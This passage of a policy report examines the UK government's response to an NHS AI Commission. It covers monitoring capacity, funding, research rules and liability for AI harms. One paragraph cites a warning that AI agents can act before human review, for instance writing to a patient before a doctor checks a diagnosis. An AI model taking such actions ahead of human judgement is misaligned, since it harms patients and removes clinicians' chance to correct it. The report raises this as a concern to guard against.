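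Few people in the same poll were worried about bias between ethnic groups, but the regulator has to be stricter about it than the public's level of concern would suggest. The workshop participants, who had time to think about fairness, would presumably agree.

A review of research on public attitudes by the Ada Lovelace Institute found that people's views of AI change with the risks, benefits and context they perceive. People in 2026 were mostly imagining AI as an assistant, so their preferences may be a poor guide to what they will want from a tool that works alone. The Institute has argued for public participation in regulating AI, and the MHRA could involve the public in particular decisions. Before it relaxed supervision of a stroke tool, for example, it could tell a group of patients how many strokes the tool had missed and how much sooner people had received treatment, and ask whether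 they thought the trade-off was fair.

The MHRA should have more freedom to set aside a quick poll answer than a view people still hold after hearing the arguments against it, but in either case it should explain why. There are reasonable arguments against offering an opt-out from every use of AI. The MHRA gave none of them, and did not mention opting out, in the press release that presented the recommendations as a direct response to the public.

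## Reactions to the recommendations and what carrying them out requires

The government accepted all 44 recommendations less than four weeks after the Commission published them. So far it has mostly promised guidance, consultation and further planning. Professional bodies and industry also welcomed the recommendations, but some raised problems that acceptance does not solve. The biggest practical problem is that hospitals may lack the staff and data systems to monitor AI well. It is also unclear who pays when AI harms a patient.

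### What the government has promised

The response the MHRA published on 6 October gives initial next steps for every recommendation. A full timetable, showing who is responsible for what, is due by spring 2027. The MHRA's press release, *Government backs recommendations of NHS doctors-led AI Commission* (2026), gives dates for a few steps.

| Step | Date |
|---|---|
| Applications for the third phase of the AI Airlock, the MHRA's testing programme | Opened 6 October 2026 |
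| Selection of the first companies | November 2026 |
| Draft guidance on managing changes to AI devices | By December 2026 |
| Timetable for all 44 recommendations | By spring 2027 |
| Consultation on which AI products are devices and how to classify them | 2027 |
| Staged authorisation | No date |

Staged authorisation was the first proposal the MHRA described when it announced the recommendations in September. In October the government committed only to "exploring" it. This is reasonable, since nobody has yet settled how much evidence a new model would need, but it leaves ministers free to drop the idea.

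The guidance on changes should help makers sooner, but they cannot safely rely on the draft because the MHRA may alter it. New risk classes will take much longer because they need regulations as well as the consultation, and makers would probably get time to adjust. An app now in Class I that advises people with chest pain is therefore likely to stay there throughout 2027.

Alastair Denniston, the Commission's chair, was "delighted" with the response, according to Healthcare Today's *Government accepts doctor-led AI use in healthcare recommendations in full* (2026). He said the new phase of the Airlock put the Commission's approach into action "from day one". That is true only for the companies that take part. The previous phase had room for only seven, and the programme does not change the requirements for other makers.

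### What other organisations want

The MHRA's September press release included reactions under the heading "Additional supportive quotes". Several came from organisations that had helped the Commission, such as ABHI, which sat on its technology working group. Their praise is weak evidence that the recommendations are good, but their requests are more informative.

#### Safety investigators

HSSIB has begun investigating ambient voice technology in hospitals. Its interim chief executive, Rosie Benneyworth, said the technology is accelerating but its effects on safety are not fully understood. The investigation could be especially useful because HSSIB can examine how staff use these note-takers even where device law does not cover them.

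Benneyworth agreed with the Commission that no single organisation can manage the safety of AI, and wanted patients and staff to have easy ways to raise concerns. This is harder to arrange when several organisations share responsibility. A radiographer who notices that an AI tool misreads scans of patients with metal implants could tell the company, the hospital's IT department or the MHRA, through its Yellow Card scheme. Unless all three share their reports, each may see only one case.

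#### Research or ordinary care

The Health Research Authority (HRA) had asked the Commission to clarify when work with AI counts as research. The Commission responded with recommendations that recognise the HRA's role in explaining this to hospitals and developers. The HRA also has a two-year plan to give clearer guidance and improve its processes.

A hospital that introduces an approved tool and checks how well it works there is usually evaluating its own service. If it randomly gives half its patients an AI-read scan to find out whether such tools work in general, it is doing research. Staged authorisation would fall between these cases. If the HRA decides it counts as research, hospitals may need ethical approval and patients' consent, which would slow the scheme down but give patients more say.

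#### Radiologists

The Royal College of Radiologists (2026) was particularly pleased with the support for monitoring devices once they are in use, which it said would give doctors confidence in AI. The college has good reason to care, because in the King's College London poll more people would blame the doctor than anyone else if AI contributed to a missed problem. Radiologists who know that a tool's misses rose last month can check the next scan more closely, when they might otherwise trust the tool too much.

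The college urged the government and the MHRA to act "without delay" and promised to support training in AI for doctors. It did not say how radiologists would find time for the monitoring, much of which would need their judgement.

#### Companies

ABHI praised the Commission's "predictable" approach, and the BioIndustry Association, which represents life sciences companies, asked for predictable routes to market "from regulation through to adoption". Predictability can matter more to a small company than leniency. A company with enough money for 18 months can plan for a strict test that takes a year, but a lighter review of unknown length could bankrupt it.

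Staged authorisation could make approval less predictable, because the MHRA would decide at more than one point whether a model may go further. Publishing in advance the results a model must achieve would help companies and let the public see how strict the requirements are. Approval would still not guarantee sales, since each hospital decides what to buy.

#### AI that acts

Cambridge University's ai@cam warns that AI agents, which carry out tasks rather than only give advice, can create "agentic debt". This builds up when they displace the points at which people would normally use their judgement. If an agent reads a scan report, books a follow-up scan and writes to the patient, a doctor who reviews the case the next day can still correct the diagnosis, but the patient will already have had the letter. ai@cam suggests limits on which actions AI may take. In this example, such limits would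 protect patients better than a check at the end.

### Whether the NHS can monitor AI

Jennifer Dixon said the "real test" was whether the NHS has the capacity, skills and systems to use AI safely "at the scale now needed". She had made a similar case in an April blog post for the MHRA, *How to seize the growing opportunities of AI and technology ahead* (Dixon, 2026), which stressed the need for stronger evaluation and oversight across the whole health system.

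The MHRA can order a company to report how well its tool performs, but the company cannot find out by itself which patients later turned out to have cancer. Hospitals hold that information, and their staff have to collect it.

Suppose a hospital uses ten AI tools and each month checks 100 results from each against the patients' final diagnoses. At ten minutes per check, this would take about 167 hours a month, slightly more than one full-time job. If 200 hospital organisations each paid someone £60,000 a year to do this, it would cost £12 million a year. The NHS could afford that, but it might struggle to find 200 people who understand both scans and statistics and are not already needed elsewhere.

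Checking scans at random would also be a poor way to find missed cancers. If one scan in 100 shows cancer, a sample of 100 contains about one. The hospital would do better to start with patients who have a confirmed cancer and check the tool's results for their earlier scans. This requires linking its cancer records with stored AI results, including for patients diagnosed at another hospital.

NHS leaders, who have seen technology programmes go wrong before, said at a discussion in July that strong data, governance and processes must come before wider use of AI (Global Government Forum, *‘Groundhog Day’*, 2026). Before the recommendations, Patient Safety Learning had argued that AI may need to be evaluated for significantly longer than other medical devices. If so, the work of evaluation would grow as the NHS bought more tools, because hospitals would have to keep checking the old ones.

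#### Older safety standards

The NHS in England already has safety standards for health software. DCB0129 applies to makers and DCB0160 to the organisations that use the software. Both require them to identify what could go wrong and reduce the risk. The standards can apply to software that is not a medical device, including AI note-takers.

But Khozam, an NHS pharmacist, pointed out in *We need to act fast to close the NHS AI safety gap* (2025) that the standards were last substantively updated in 2018 and build on a framework from 2013. They could not have been written to cover programs that write fluent summaries but can invent symptoms.

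Patient Safety Learning wants the current review of these standards to consider the oversight of AI. Revising the standards may be the quickest way to protect patients from unreliable note-takers, because it would not have to wait for Parliament to change the definition of a medical device. A revised standard could require makers to measure how often their product leaves out a medicine, and surgeries to check a sample of notes.

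### The MHRA's own resources

BMJ Group's *Regulating AI in healthcare* says it is unclear whether regulatory capacity and infrastructure can keep pace as the NHS moves from small pilots to using AI across the system. The MHRA has obtained three more years of government funding for the Airlock, enough to study roughly 20 more products if each year covers about as many as the second phase did. Those studies should teach the agency a lot about monitoring, but the funding does not pay for staff to read regular performance reports on every AI device in the country.

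HTN's *Government accepts 15 recommendations on the regulation of AI* (2025) reported in March 2025 that the government had accepted long-term funding for regulating AI "in principle", in response to earlier advisers. DHSC said it supported appropriate funding for the MHRA, "taking into account all of its functions". This leaves the funding for AI unsettled, because the MHRA also has to regulate medicines and the two would compete for money.

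The timetable due in spring 2027 will show the government's intentions better than the number of recommendations it accepted. If the government uses the timetable to give the MHRA new duties without funding them, the agency will have to do them badly or take staff from other work.

### Producing evidence quickly enough

The Health Foundation returned to these problems after the government's response. On 9 October it published *AI in health care is changing what we mean by risk* (2026), about what regulation needs to keep up with AI. Ten days later, *Making rapid evaluation of AI in health care a reality* (Ereira, 2026) described the Foundation's work with others on testing AI tools faster.

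The Foundation also held a summit in October with speakers from the UK, the US, Singapore and South Korea. Lawrence (2026) wrote about it on 9 November in *Three takeaways from our 2026 AI in the NHS Summit*. Patient Safety Learning summarises the main points as the uneven distribution of AI's benefits, the difficulty of producing enough evidence, and how the UK can make the most of its assets.

Most of the public wants strong proof before AI tools are widely used, but that proof is hard to produce. If a trial takes two years and the maker updates its tool every six months, the results will describe a version several updates old. Introducing a tool in stages is faster. If 12 hospitals adopt it, two each month, researchers can compare those that have it with those still waiting, and finish in about six months. This works well for outcomes that hospitals can measure soon, such as the time from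 scan to treatment, but is much less useful for cancers that come to light years later.

Staged authorisation carries a particular risk of uneven benefits. If the best-prepared hospitals try new models first, patients of struggling hospitals might wait longest, even if they had more to gain. The MHRA could include some struggling hospitals early, but these hospitals would need extra staff to supervise the models.

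### Who pays when AI causes harm

Most respondents to the Commission's call for evidence were dissatisfied with the current law on liability. Liability covers both whether an injured patient receives compensation and whether the NHS or the manufacturer ultimately pays it.

A patient who sues an NHS hospital normally has to prove negligence, meaning that the care fell below a reasonable standard and caused the harm. If the claim succeeds, the NHS usually pays, not the individual doctor. The NHS may then try to recover some of the money from the company that made the AI tool, which is easier with a good contract.

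If an AI tool misses a tumour and the radiologist accepts its result, the patient may be unable to prove negligence when other competent radiologists would have done the same. The patient could sue the maker instead. Under the Consumer Protection Act 1987, the maker of a defective product can be liable even if it was careful, but it is uncertain whether software supplied on its own counts as a product under the Act.

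A patient whose tumour was missed would have to show that the tool was less safe than people are entitled to expect. The miss alone would not prove this, because even a tool that finds 95 of every 100 tumours, which is probably very good, misses five. An official minimum standard for accuracy would give a court something to compare the tool with, but the Commission does not appear to have proposed one.

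The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a legal group chaired by the Master of the Rolls, a senior judge, has been preparing a statement on liability for harm caused by AI. In September, the law firm Browne Jacobson expected it shortly. The taskforce has already confirmed that AI has no legal personality in England and Wales, so a patient cannot sue the AI and a court has to look for a responsible person or organisation. The statement should help lawyers predict how courts will apply existing law, but it cannot create a new right to compensation.

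The government has promised to improve access to redress where "standards of care fall below expectations", but this leaves out patients harmed by AI even though their care met the expected standard. Ministers could cover these patients with a scheme that pays without proof of fault, as the UK already does for people severely disabled by certain vaccines. Patients would still have to show that the AI caused the harm, which is difficult if, for example, it missed a tumour that might have been fatal anyway.

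Makers could fund the scheme through a charge on each use. If a tool read a million scans a year and five patients each received £100,000, the charge would be 50p a scan, plus the cost of running the scheme.
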